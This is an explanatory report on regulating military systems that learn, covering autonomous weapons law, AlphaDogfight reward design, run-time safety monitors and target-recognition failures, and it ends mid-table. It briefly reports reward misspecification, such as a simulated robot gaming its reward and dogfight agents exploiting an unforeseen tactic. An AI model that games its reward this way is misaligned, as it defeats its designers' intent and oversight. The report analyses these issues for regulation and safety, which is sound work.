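# Regulating military systems that learn and are hard to predict or explain

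## What a learning weapon is and why its behaviour is hard to foresee

A learning weapon relies, for some of its functions, on software that learned its behaviour from data or by trial and error. Programmers write the training procedure but not the rules that the finished software follows. Armed forces want such software because it can handle tasks for which explicit rules are hard to write, such as recognising a half-hidden vehicle in video. The lack of written rules also makes the software hard to predict and often impossible to explain. This makes it harder to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which obliges whoever launches an attack to weigh its effects beforehand.

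Governments discuss the problem mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate derives from international humanitarian law, and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

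### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A person launches it but does not pick the particular target. According to the ICRC, the weapon's sensors register heat, shape, movement or speed, and it applies force when the readings fit a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting with independent experts, uses this uncertainty to distinguish an autonomous weapon from a missile aimed at a chosen building, however long the missile takes to arrive.

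The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator. Air-defence systems are the standard example of autonomy without learning. They fire at an incoming object if its speed and trajectory meet criteria that somebody wrote and that anyone with the source code can read. Plenty of military software learns but is not an autonomous weapon, because it steers a vehicle or sorts surveillance images and has no role in targeting.

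A decision-support system analyses data and gives a person an assessment or a recommendation, for instance about what to attack, and the person then decides. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* treats software whose output directly initiates an attack as effectively an autonomous weapon. The distinction is less clear in practice, because people tend to over-trust machine outputs, a tendency known as automation bias. The ICRC warns that users under time pressure may rubber-stamp what the software recommends. An officer who approves each recommendation within seconds is legally the decision-maker, but may know little more about the target than someone who launched an autonomous weapon. The difficulties of learning software therefore extend to decision-support systems.

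A human can influence a weapon's choice of target even when software makes the final decision. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone recently selected a target and bombed it successfully, relying partly on a map that a human had drawn.

### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

Suppose a developer wants software that tells tanks from lorries in aerial video. The older method is to write rules about length, tracks and turrets. The learning method starts with examples, often a great many. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence is set to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. In supervised learning, the most common method for image recognition, people label each example as a tank or a lorry.

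The developer then chooses a model, a mathematical function f(x; θ), where x is an image and θ stands for the parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers. At first the parameters are arbitrary and the output is useless. The training procedure runs an image through the function, compares the output with the label, and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After very many repetitions, the average loss over the examples becomes small. The developer tests the model on images held back from training and stops if the score is good enough. The ICRC lists judging what is good enough among the general difficulties of the method.

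The average loss covers only the examples, so training does not directly constrain the output for an image unlike any of them. The function still returns an answer, as it does for every input, but nobody chose or checked that answer. Two sets of parameters can score equally well on all the examples and still give different answers for an unfamiliar image, such as one of a tank under snow.

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, needs no labelled examples. The developer writes a reward function, which scores how well the software is doing but does not specify how it should succeed. The software then acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and learns a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking each available action a in each situation s. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the expected total reward.

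A system trained by reinforcement learning can earn its reward in unexpected ways. In one experiment that the ICRC recounts, a simulated six-legged robot was rewarded for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It learned to flip onto its back and move along on its elbows, so that its feet never touched the ground. The ICRC compares reinforcement learning to a drop of water landing on top of an unknown mountain: an observer can predict that it will end up in the lake below, but not by what route. This comparison may understate the problem, because the robot's designers also misjudged the outcome. Moving a policy from a simulation to a physical machine adds another difficulty, because a simulation never reproduces the world exactly and the policy may depend on the inaccurate parts.

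Either method produces a file of numbers. An engineer can read all of them and still not know how the software will respond to a new input.

### Frozen models, retraining and learning in use

A frozen model is a trained system whose parameters no longer change while it is in use. It can still surprise its users, because it keeps receiving new inputs. But testers examine the same software that goes into the field, and if it fails, engineers can rerun that version on the recorded data.

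Periodic retraining means that developers gather new data, train a new version of the model and install it in place of the old one. The model does not change between updates. War creates a strong demand for updates, which may be needed every week if the enemy changes its methods of deception that often. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the United States Military Academy, describes a symposium exercise in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks. The friendly force's sensors then failed to recognise the tanks as military objectives, and a software update followed.

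In learning in use, also called online learning, a system's parameters keep changing after deployment in response to the data it encounters. Each change produces a version that nobody has tested. The ICRC gives the civilian example of a chatbot that kept learning from the public after its release and soon expressed extremist views.

The word "self-learning" blurs these differences. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) records that the Group of Governmental Experts used the phrase "self-learning and evolution" in its 2019 report. The phrase sounds like a description of learning in use, but "self-learning" can also ordinarily describe a program that acquired its policy by playing against itself in a simulator, and whose parameters the developer then fixed. More loosely, it can describe a target recogniser that engineers retrain each month on footage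 from its own cameras. A rule against "self-learning weapons" could therefore cover nearly every learning system or almost none, depending on who reads it. Whether a system keeps changing also matters for the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties, because the review is much easier to apply to a system that stays the same.

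Most known military systems appear either to be frozen before deployment or not to learn at all, but the evidence is indirect. Existing autonomous weapons generally run on hand-written rules. The ICRC also observed in 2019 that developers of civilian applications usually stop training a system before deploying it, because combining the two phases leads to more errors and failures. That reason should apply at least as strongly to weapons, though this is an inference and not a count of fielded systems. However, Thomas (2026) reports in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones as they try to counter new threats, so this seems to be more a plan than established practice. If nothing else is public about a military system, "frozen" is a sensible first guess, but it may soon be out of date.

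### Reliability, predictability and explainability

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly. Predictability is how well a user can foresee what the system will do in given circumstances, and with what effects. Explainability is how far a person can find out why the system produced a particular output. People often use these words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about regulation.

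A system can be unreliable and still predictable because, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out, its failures may be foreseeable. If a sensor never works in fog, a commander can leave it behind on foggy days.

The anti-personnel landmine is explainable yet unpredictable. It goes off whenever more than a certain weight presses on it, so anyone can explain an explosion afterwards. It may also be extremely reliable. But the person who lays it cannot say who will step on it, or when. The ICRC uses the mine to distinguish predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowledge of the process by which a weapon works, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowledge of the outcome. Mines are predictable only in the narrow sense. The consequences for civilians have been severe, and states prohibited mines by treaty in 1997.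 The same analysis applies to loitering weapons that target radars. Such a weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, circles until it detects a particular radar signature and then dives on the source. Its user understands the mechanism completely but does not know which radar it will hit, or whether civilians will be next to it.

A deep neural network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs can be reliable yet unexplainable. (A deep neural network is a model built from many layers of simple calculations, and most current image recognition uses one.) It might label nearly every picture correctly for years without providing a reason for any label. The missing reasons matter little as long as the pictures keep coming from the same sort of camera and show the same sort of pet. They begin to matter when something changes, because a person who does not know which features of the picture the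 network depends on cannot tell which changes are harmless.

All autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, because the environment triggers them at a time and place the user does not know. The ICRC argues that machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, so the user may be unsure both what the weapon will meet and how it will respond. In more recent guidance, the ICRC combines the two senses. It considers an autonomous weapon unpredictable if a human user cannot understand, predict and explain its functioning and effects, and it argues that states should ban such weapons.

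### What predictability depends on

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), UNIDIR's fullest treatment of the subject, examines what it means for a military system to be predictable and understandable, and what level of each is appropriate in a given use. A later digest of UNIDIR's research, by Spazian and colleagues, reports the central finding that both qualities vary with the system's surroundings and with how well the people involved can understand it, and that neither can be measured universally. For example, an engineer who tested a drone over a desert may find it quite predictable, while a conscript who launches it over a town may find it baffling.

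How predictable a weapon is depends first on its task and environment. A weapon that fires only at fast objects on a collision course with a ship has few options, while one that searches for enemy vehicles has many. Air and sea are simpler settings than land, which is one reason aircraft had dependable autopilots long before anyone could build a dependable self-driving car. Armed conflict adds an opponent who is trying to deceive the sensors. Even without deception, the conditions in which a system operates may differ from those in its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Spazian and colleagues list such discrepancies among the most common data faults in autonomous systems.

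A longer mission exposes the weapon to more variation. An air-defence system that a crew switches to autonomous mode for a few minutes encounters a narrow range of conditions. A drone that searches a wide area for hours encounters a much wider range, and the situation its user had in mind at launch may no longer exist.

The number of interacting systems can matter even more. Ten drones form 45 pairs that might affect one another, and 300 drones form 44,850, not counting interactions among three or more. Spazian and colleagues warn of hidden interactions and feedback loops, both among the components of a single weapon and between weapons. They think these are more likely when the components rely on machine learning.

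The last factor is the capacity to learn. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, citing Holland Michel, treat adaptive capability as a source of hazard that can also improve performance. A drone that adapts overnight to tyres on tanks is more useful the next morning, but the previous day's test results are a less reliable basis for predicting its behaviour.

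A commander can control several of these factors without changing the software, by narrowing the task, choosing an empty stretch of sea, setting a time limit or launching one drone instead of fifty. This is why the ICRC regards operational constraints as a way to make consequences more predictable even where the software is opaque, although they do not make its outputs explainable.

Testing, the other obvious remedy, can only partly solve the problem. Testers cannot try every input, and according to the ICRC they cannot even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have covered. If n independent trials produce no failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand. This estimate of reliability holds only where the battlefield resembles the test conditions,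 and it does not identify which cases will go wrong. If the system learns in use, the count of trials, strictly speaking, starts again whenever the parameters change.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts a failure found in testing with one that was missed. If tests show that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for a group of people, and this never came up in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over. Holland Michel (2021) calls failures like the second "known unknowns". He argues that they are inevitable, because data in the field differ from data in development, but that nobody can anticipate the particular failure.

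Not everyone accepts that predictability deserves this much attention. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) asks what "predictability" would even require, and doubts that *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024)

One alternative to focusing on predictability is to look at how developers build and test a weapon and how tightly its users limit it, since an autonomous weapon can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours. Criticism of the term "predictability" has some force. Blanchard and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to the concept, agree that predictability is a spectrum with no obvious line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. They add that a very unpredictable system with negligible effects might be tolerable. But the alternative still depends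 on predictability, since users confine a weapon to a narrow range of behaviours because they can foresee what it will do there.

### What an attacker must judge in advance

Three rules of IHL govern the conduct of an attack. The rule of distinction allows attackers to direct force only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions obliges attackers to take feasible steps to reduce the risk to civilians, such as striking when a street is empty. The ICRC stresses that applying these rules requires judgements about the specific context, which the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make themselves and cannot transfer to software.

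The proportionality rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated", so it applies to the attacker's forecast at the time of the attack. A commander who forecast carefully and turned out to be wrong has not necessarily broken the rule, but one who had no basis for a forecast never made the judgement it requires.

A commander's forecast of what a rule-based weapon will do starts with the triggers its designer specified. The commander learns these from manuals and training, and adds what is known about the place and the people in it. The designer of a learning weapon has no such specification to pass on, and can supply only a description of the training data or the reward function, together with test results. This evidence of how the weapon will behave varies in quality and comes from conditions that may not match the battlefield. The attacker must therefore anticipate effects that the designer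 did not specify. This is the central regulatory difficulty, and it arises even when everyone involved is competent and acts in good faith.

How serious the problem is depends on the system. It is mild for a target recogniser that no longer learns and that a navy uses for ten minutes at sea, and extremely severe for a swarm that keeps learning while in use over a city. It therefore makes sense to examine particular cases and ask in each what could not be foreseen, who was supposed to foresee it, and what rule would have helped.

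## Air combat software trained by trial and error

A dogfight is a close-range fight between aircraft in which each pilot tries to aim a gun at the other. It suits reinforcement learning because a computer can simulate a fight much faster than real time and score the result without human help. Since 2020, engineers have moved agents (software that chooses actions) trained this way from simulators to real fighter jets. Dogfighting is a fairly easy case for a learning weapon because civilians are seldom close by. It is also a good test of how far engineers can contain behaviour they did not design.

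### The AlphaDogfight trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began with a contest run by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's account of the contest. Eight teams entered, from small companies to the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. They met in November 2019, in January 2020, and at a public final in August 2020.

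The laboratory supplied practice opponents of increasing difficulty. One, called Zombie, flew straight and level. Another chose scripted manoeuvres according to the state of the fight. The hardest had learned without examples of human flying, through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the newest version of an agent fights frozen copies of earlier versions. Once the newest version wins often enough, a copy of it joins the pool of opponents and training continues.

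In the semi-finals, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron Systems, a small company, beat Aurora by 17 to 2. Heron won the final against Lockheed by 16 to 4. Its agent then faced a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The agent won 5–0, mostly with quick kills at the merge, when two aircraft first pass each other. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight.

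The simulator gave the agent the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. An Air Force weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the event told Aviation Today (2020) that Heron's aim was "superhuman", but warned that such perfect information is never available in a real war. The 5–0 score is therefore good evidence that trial and error can produce winning tactics, but we can infer little from it about how the same agent would do with a real radar.

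### A reward function for a dogfight

Lockheed's team published its reward function in full, in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The simulator fired no bullets. An aircraft inflicted damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet the damage per second was

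D = (3000 − d) / 2500,

which gives 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. A fight ended when one aircraft had no health left or after 300 seconds. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck", lost at once.

An untrained agent that moves its controls at random will almost never keep its aircraft pointed at the opponent, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. Developers deal with this through reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent for intermediate steps that they believe lead to success. Lockheed's engineers took advice from fighter pilots and built three policies, each with its own shaped reward. A fourth policy, the selector, chose among the three ten times a second.

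Two angles matter most. Let t be the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, divided by 180 degrees, so that t = 0 means the agent is pointing straight at its target. Let a be the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent, also divided by 180 degrees, so that a = 0 means the agent is directly behind and a = 1 means it is directly in front. The "control zone" policy, meant to fly like a careful pilot, received this reward for its position:

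r = (t − 2) · S(a) − t + 1, where S(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−18(a − ½))).

S is close to 0 when the agent is behind its opponent and close to 1 when it is in front. The two "shooter" policies replaced this formula with a simpler one that ignores a altogether:

r = −t^(4/9).

Putting a few situations into both formulas gives these values, rounded:

| Situation | t | a | Control zone | Shooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
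| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Beside the opponent, pointing at it | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on, pointing at it | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent directly behind, agent pointing away | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The control-zone formula scores meeting an opponent nose to nose as badly as having one on your tail. The shooter formula gives its highest possible score, 0, to a head-on approach as well as to one from behind. The shooters also received a bonus for holding the opponent in their sights and a penalty for being in the opponent's. In a symmetrical head-on pass, the bonus and penalty roughly cancel, so the pass benefits whichever aircraft lines up its shot first. Software that corrects its aim 50 times a second has a good chance of doing so. Pope and colleagues write that the shooter policies "learn to attack from all sides, including head on".

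The training method also made the agent give little weight to later rewards, because it multiplied their value by 0.99 for each step of delay. At 50 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one, which favours a quick shot over a long chase.

Reward misspecification occurs when a reward function gives high scores to behaviour its designers did not want. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping is prone to it, because the agent optimises the formula rather than the purpose behind it. Whether the head-on attacks are an example depends on that purpose. Lockheed's engineers do not describe them as a fault, and they were not one in a contest scored on damage. Lockheed's agent took second place and, like Heron's, beat the human pilot 5–0, with shots from head on and from the side. The same formula would be badly misspecified for an aircraft that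 had to train alongside people.

### A tactic that pilots may not practise

DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks, which human pilots rarely get to rehearse. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), the manual that governs air-to-air training, requires attackers to stop using weapons in any gun attack "exceeding 135 degrees aspect inside 9,000 feet slant range". Aspect is measured from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is exactly head-on. The simulator's gun reached only 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot the agents took fell inside the forbidden region. The U.S. Navy's training manual *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01* also states that "head-on guns are prohibited".

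Both are training rules. The Air Force lists its rule under aircraft separation, next to a 500-foot minimum distance between aircraft, evidently to stop pilots from colliding in peacetime. The law of war does not forbid shooting at an enemy fighter from the front. The agents had found a lawful and effective tactic that their opponent had good reason not to expect, because he had been trained to avoid it. The scoring rules that Pope and colleagues describe included no penalty for a near miss, so the agents, unlike the pilots, were not trained to avoid one.

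Lockheed's team found that identical networks given identical inputs produced slightly different outputs, by about one part in a million, when they ran on different types of graphics processor. The team suspected rounding. Repeated 50 times a second, the differences grew until the agent lost some fights it would have won. The team solved the problem by cutting the numbers off after a few decimal places. Nothing in the model had changed, so freezing a model's parameters does not fully fix its behaviour unless the hardware also stays the same. This may matter more to anyone testing such software than the more dramatic findings from Lockheed's work.

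### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA next put agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A (VISTA), an F-16 modified to fly experimental control software. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers uploaded their agents in early December 2022 and flew them several times over a few days. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights by September 2023 and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. That figure probably understates how much the agents' behaviour changed, because retraining can alter every parameter of a network without changing any code.

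In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base. According to the base, the tests built up gradually from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second. Two pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout, monitoring it and switching between agents to compare them. Defense News (2024) reports that they never had to take over.

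FLYING adds that the software followed all the training rules. If those included the Air Force's rule on gun attacks, the agents could not use the tactic that won the 2020 contest. They could still make the close passes, because the manual restricts the shot and allows aircraft to approach to 500 feet. Engineers had evidently found a way to limit the agents' behaviour, but 21 flights with pilots ready to intervene cannot establish that the failure rate is low.

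### How to put limits on an agent

The weakest kind of limit is a penalty in the reward function, which an agent will accept if the expected gain is large enough. Lockheed's reward subtracted up to 4 points as the aircraft neared the hard deck, and each of the three low-level policies learned to stay above it. The engineers had to add the penalty again for the selector, because switching among the three policies could still produce a dangerous descent. In the team's evaluations, an early version lost 5 of 300 fights by flying too low, and the version entered in the final lost none that way. But by the 3/n rule of thumb, that result only supports a claim that the crash rate is at most about one per hundred fights, which no air force would accept with people on board.

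A run-time monitor, a much simpler program separate from the agent, enforces a hard limit on what the agent can do. Engineers first define a flight envelope, the permitted range of altitude, speed, load on the airframe and distance from other aircraft. The monitor then checks continuously whether the aircraft could still get back to safety if the agent lost control at that moment. If recovery is about to become impossible, the monitor disconnects the agent and flies a recovery manoeuvre that engineers wrote and tested in advance.

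Suppose an aircraft with a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet is descending at 500 feet per second. The monitor needs half a second to react, and the recovery pulls up with a net acceleration of 130 feet per second squared, about four times gravity. The aircraft loses 250 feet during the delay and v²/2a, or about 960 feet, in the pull-up, so the monitor must take over at around 2,200 feet. This calculation uses no information about the agent, so it holds whether the agent is diving to escape, because of a training flaw, or for unknown reasons, provided that the altitude reading is right and the recovery works as tested. Preventing a collision is harder because it also requires assumptions about how the other aircraft might move.

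Test aircraft built for experimental control software commonly carry a monitor of this kind, with a safety pilot as a further safeguard. It is unclear whether one ever intervened during the X-62A's dogfights. The agents also appear to have been frozen in flight, but this is an inference. The pilots were comparing several finished agents in the air, which would make little sense if each kept changing, and the known software changes could have been made on the ground between flights.

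### Centaur and the American programmes at the end of 2026

The German company Helsing used self-play to train an agent called Centaur for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots find each other by radar and fight with missiles. Helsing (2025) says that the agent gathers decades of simulated experience in as little as 24 hours and that it took control of a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports three flights, the third against a crewed Gripen D. Breaking Defense reports that Centaur used live sensor data on that flight. This removes one of the main artificial conditions of AlphaDogfight.

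The accounts do not quite agree. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* places the first two tests in a simulator and describes the pilot following the agent's commands on the third. Helsing's version, in which the aircraft handed over control, fits better with the other reports. The confusion may have arisen because Centaur flew the manoeuvres but only told the pilot when to fire.

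The American agents have moved from a one-of-a-kind test aircraft to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying an F-16 from the operational fleet, fitted with a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot uses a switch to hand over control or take it back. These aircraft will next be used to test agents for fights beyond visual range involving several aircraft at once. The outgoing programme manager conceded that many hard questions about trustworthiness remain for such fights.

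The largest programme is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production of two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It is buying the software that flies the missions in a separate purchase, so that it can update the software easily (D'Urso, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, 2026). Six vendors are competing to supply it (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, 2026). The planned fleet is at least 500 aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026).

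The prototypes, whose names begin with Y, have started firing missiles. In July a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 at a simulated target after an operator assigned it the engagement, TWZ reports. In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). By early December the YFQ-42 had fired a missile from its internal bay, according to Singsit (2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

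No public source confirms that the CCA's current software learned by trial and error, as the AlphaDogfight champion did. The Air Force calls the software "mission autonomy", a term that can cover hand-written rules as well as trained policies. DARPA says its own agents will eventually contribute to the CCA. The aircraft is not an autonomous weapon as it now operates. Air Data News reports that a human must decide to release a missile, and the aircraft then carries out the engagement within parameters the human has set.

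### Limits on flight and limits on targets

Every programme in this section lets software choose manoeuvres, and those with live weapons or crewed opponents leave the decision to fire to a person. This is partly caution, but there is also a technical reason. Instruments measure altitude, speed and distance, so an engineer can write limits on them as inequalities and have a simple program enforce them. If the agent then does something baffling within those limits, the worst result is usually a lost fight. Such surprises are tolerable except to a pilot flying alongside, who needs some idea of where the drone will go next.

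No instrument measures whether an object is a military objective, or whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A monitor that enforced the rule of distinction would have to recognise what the weapon was aiming at. The best available tool for that is usually another trained model, which can fail on unfamiliar images just as the weapon's own model can.

Besides narrowing a weapon's task, area and time of use, engineers have a partial substitute: a monitor that could stop the weapon from firing in every doubtful case. Holding fire is roughly a weapon's equivalent of a recovery manoeuvre. Over an empty sea, this might have little downside. In crowded airspace, where an airliner and a bomber can both appear on radar as a large return on a steady course, the monitor would either block so many shots that commanders switched it off or allow some of the shots it was meant to stop.

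## Target recognition outside its training conditions

A target recogniser produces a label and a confidence score, and the person or program that receives them must decide how much to rely on them. When conditions differ from those in training, the label can be wrong while the score stays high. Target recognition has no equivalent of an altitude limit, which a simple program could enforce.

### How a classifier produces a label and a score

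An image classifier computes one number for each label on a fixed list. Suppose the labels are "tank", "lorry" and "other", and a certain image yields 4, 1 and 0. A common formula, softmax, turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

p(tank) = e^4 / (e^4 + e^1 + e^0) ≈ 0.94.

The display then shows "tank, 94 per cent". A detector labels and scores many parts of a larger picture in the same way and draws a box around each object it finds. Developers or users set a threshold, and the system flags only objects that score above it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed targets.

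The 94 per cent is a score relative to the other labels, not a measure of how familiar the image is. Given an image of a combine harvester, the detector still divides a total of 1 among its labels, and it may give nearly all of it to "tank". *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated when its scores match its success rate, so that predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. Developers can check this on images like those used in training. In new conditions the scores are often too high or too low, and correcting them is difficult without labelled images from those conditions, which an army attacking somewhere for the first time may not have. Radar detectors also tend to be overconfident when the echoes differ from those in training, according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*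 (2026).

A classifier may also depend on features that happened to appear with the object in its training pictures. The ICRC gives the example of one trained on cats sitting on chairs, which may miss a cat on the floor or label an empty chair a cat. Camouflage mostly causes misses because it hides the features a model depends on, while dummy vehicles cause false alarms by supplying them. An enemy can also exploit patterns that no person would notice. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, made a 3-D printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. Such patterns have to work from different angles and distances, and one that fools a particular model may not fool another. An enemy who has not captured the drone's software may therefore do better with camouflage netting and plywood dummies.

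### The Air Force test of 2021

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental targeting program, first reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but 90 per cent confident that it was right. A user who trusted that score would have expected one wrong label in ten and got seven or eight. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

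This is a general's spoken summary, with no published test data behind it. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so their effects cannot be separated. Air Force Times later wrote that the model scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test, not an operation.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments come with full descriptions of their methods, and most measure performance by average precision (AP). When testers lower a detector's confidence threshold, it finds more of the objects, but more of the boxes it draws are wrong. AP averages the share of correct boxes across thresholds, so an AP of 30 per cent does not mean that 30 per cent of the boxes are right. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent.

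Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The best reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent. On small objects seen from the air, which is how many targets look from a drone, none scored above 10 per cent on a stricter version of the measure. These scores somewhat understate the detectors' performance, because some of the boxes they drew around targets lost marks only for leaving out a tank's gun barrel. But the task was also easier than a weapon's would be. The study grouped tanks and civilian cars in one "vehicle" class, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could tell them apart.

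An update that improves a detector's performance in one setting can worsen it in another. When the same team trained the detectors further on drone footage of Chinese cities, the best score on aerial images rose from 18.7 to 27.1 per cent, but the best score on images taken from the ground fell from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent.

Performance can vary just as much within a single war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran an off-the-shelf classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three videos from Ukraine. It labelled 81 per cent correctly in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third. The researchers attribute the difference to video quality. An officer who knew only the average would have expected much better results on the second video.

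A change of location alone can make a detector less accurate. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) took detectors trained on aerial photographs from New Zealand, or on a public collection, and tested them on small vehicles in Utah. The images all had the same resolution. The detectors scored between 50 and 71 per cent average precision (AP). The team, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, then generated artificial images resembling Utah and trained on those, which raised the scores to between 67 and 76 per cent. This method still required real images of Utah, each marked to show whether it contained a vehicle, and equivalent images are harder to collect over enemy territory.

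The size of the drop is hard to predict. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained versions of one detector design on different collections of heat-camera images and tested each version on the other collections. On one collection, the version trained on it scored 0.418 out of 1, while versions trained on other collections averaged 0.027. On another, versions trained on other collections averaged 0.677, close to the score of a detector trained on that collection. The researchers suspect that different ways of colouring heat images contributed, but they could not separate this from other differences between the collections.

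None of these detectors is a fielded weapon, and armies can train their own on more relevant images. The results therefore show how far performance can fall, but they are weak evidence of how well current military systems work.

Software that warns its user of unfamiliar conditions would help, and such monitoring tools exist. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that their speed matters as well as their accuracy. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers its last 500 metres in 25 seconds, so a tool that needs many images before it raises an alarm may raise it too late. The radar study notes that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot show how accurate a model is in new conditions, so a monitor can detect that the images have changed without showing how many of the model's labels are wrong.

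### Why most flagged objects may be false alarms

Even a recogniser that works exactly as its tests promised can mislead its users if real targets are rare. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military vehicles. The system detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. On average it flags 9.5 real targets and 19.8 other objects (2 per cent of 990). The share of flagged objects that are real targets is

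9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 32 per cent.

About two in three flags are therefore wrong. If a change of season raises the rate of false flags from 2 to 5 per cent, the system wrongly flags 49.5 objects, and the share of flags that are correct falls to about 16 per cent. A change that would look small in a test report thus roughly halves the chance that a flag is correct.

The result depends heavily on how common targets are. With the same 95 per cent detection rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

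| Military vehicles per 1,000 objects | 2% false flags | 5% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 16% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
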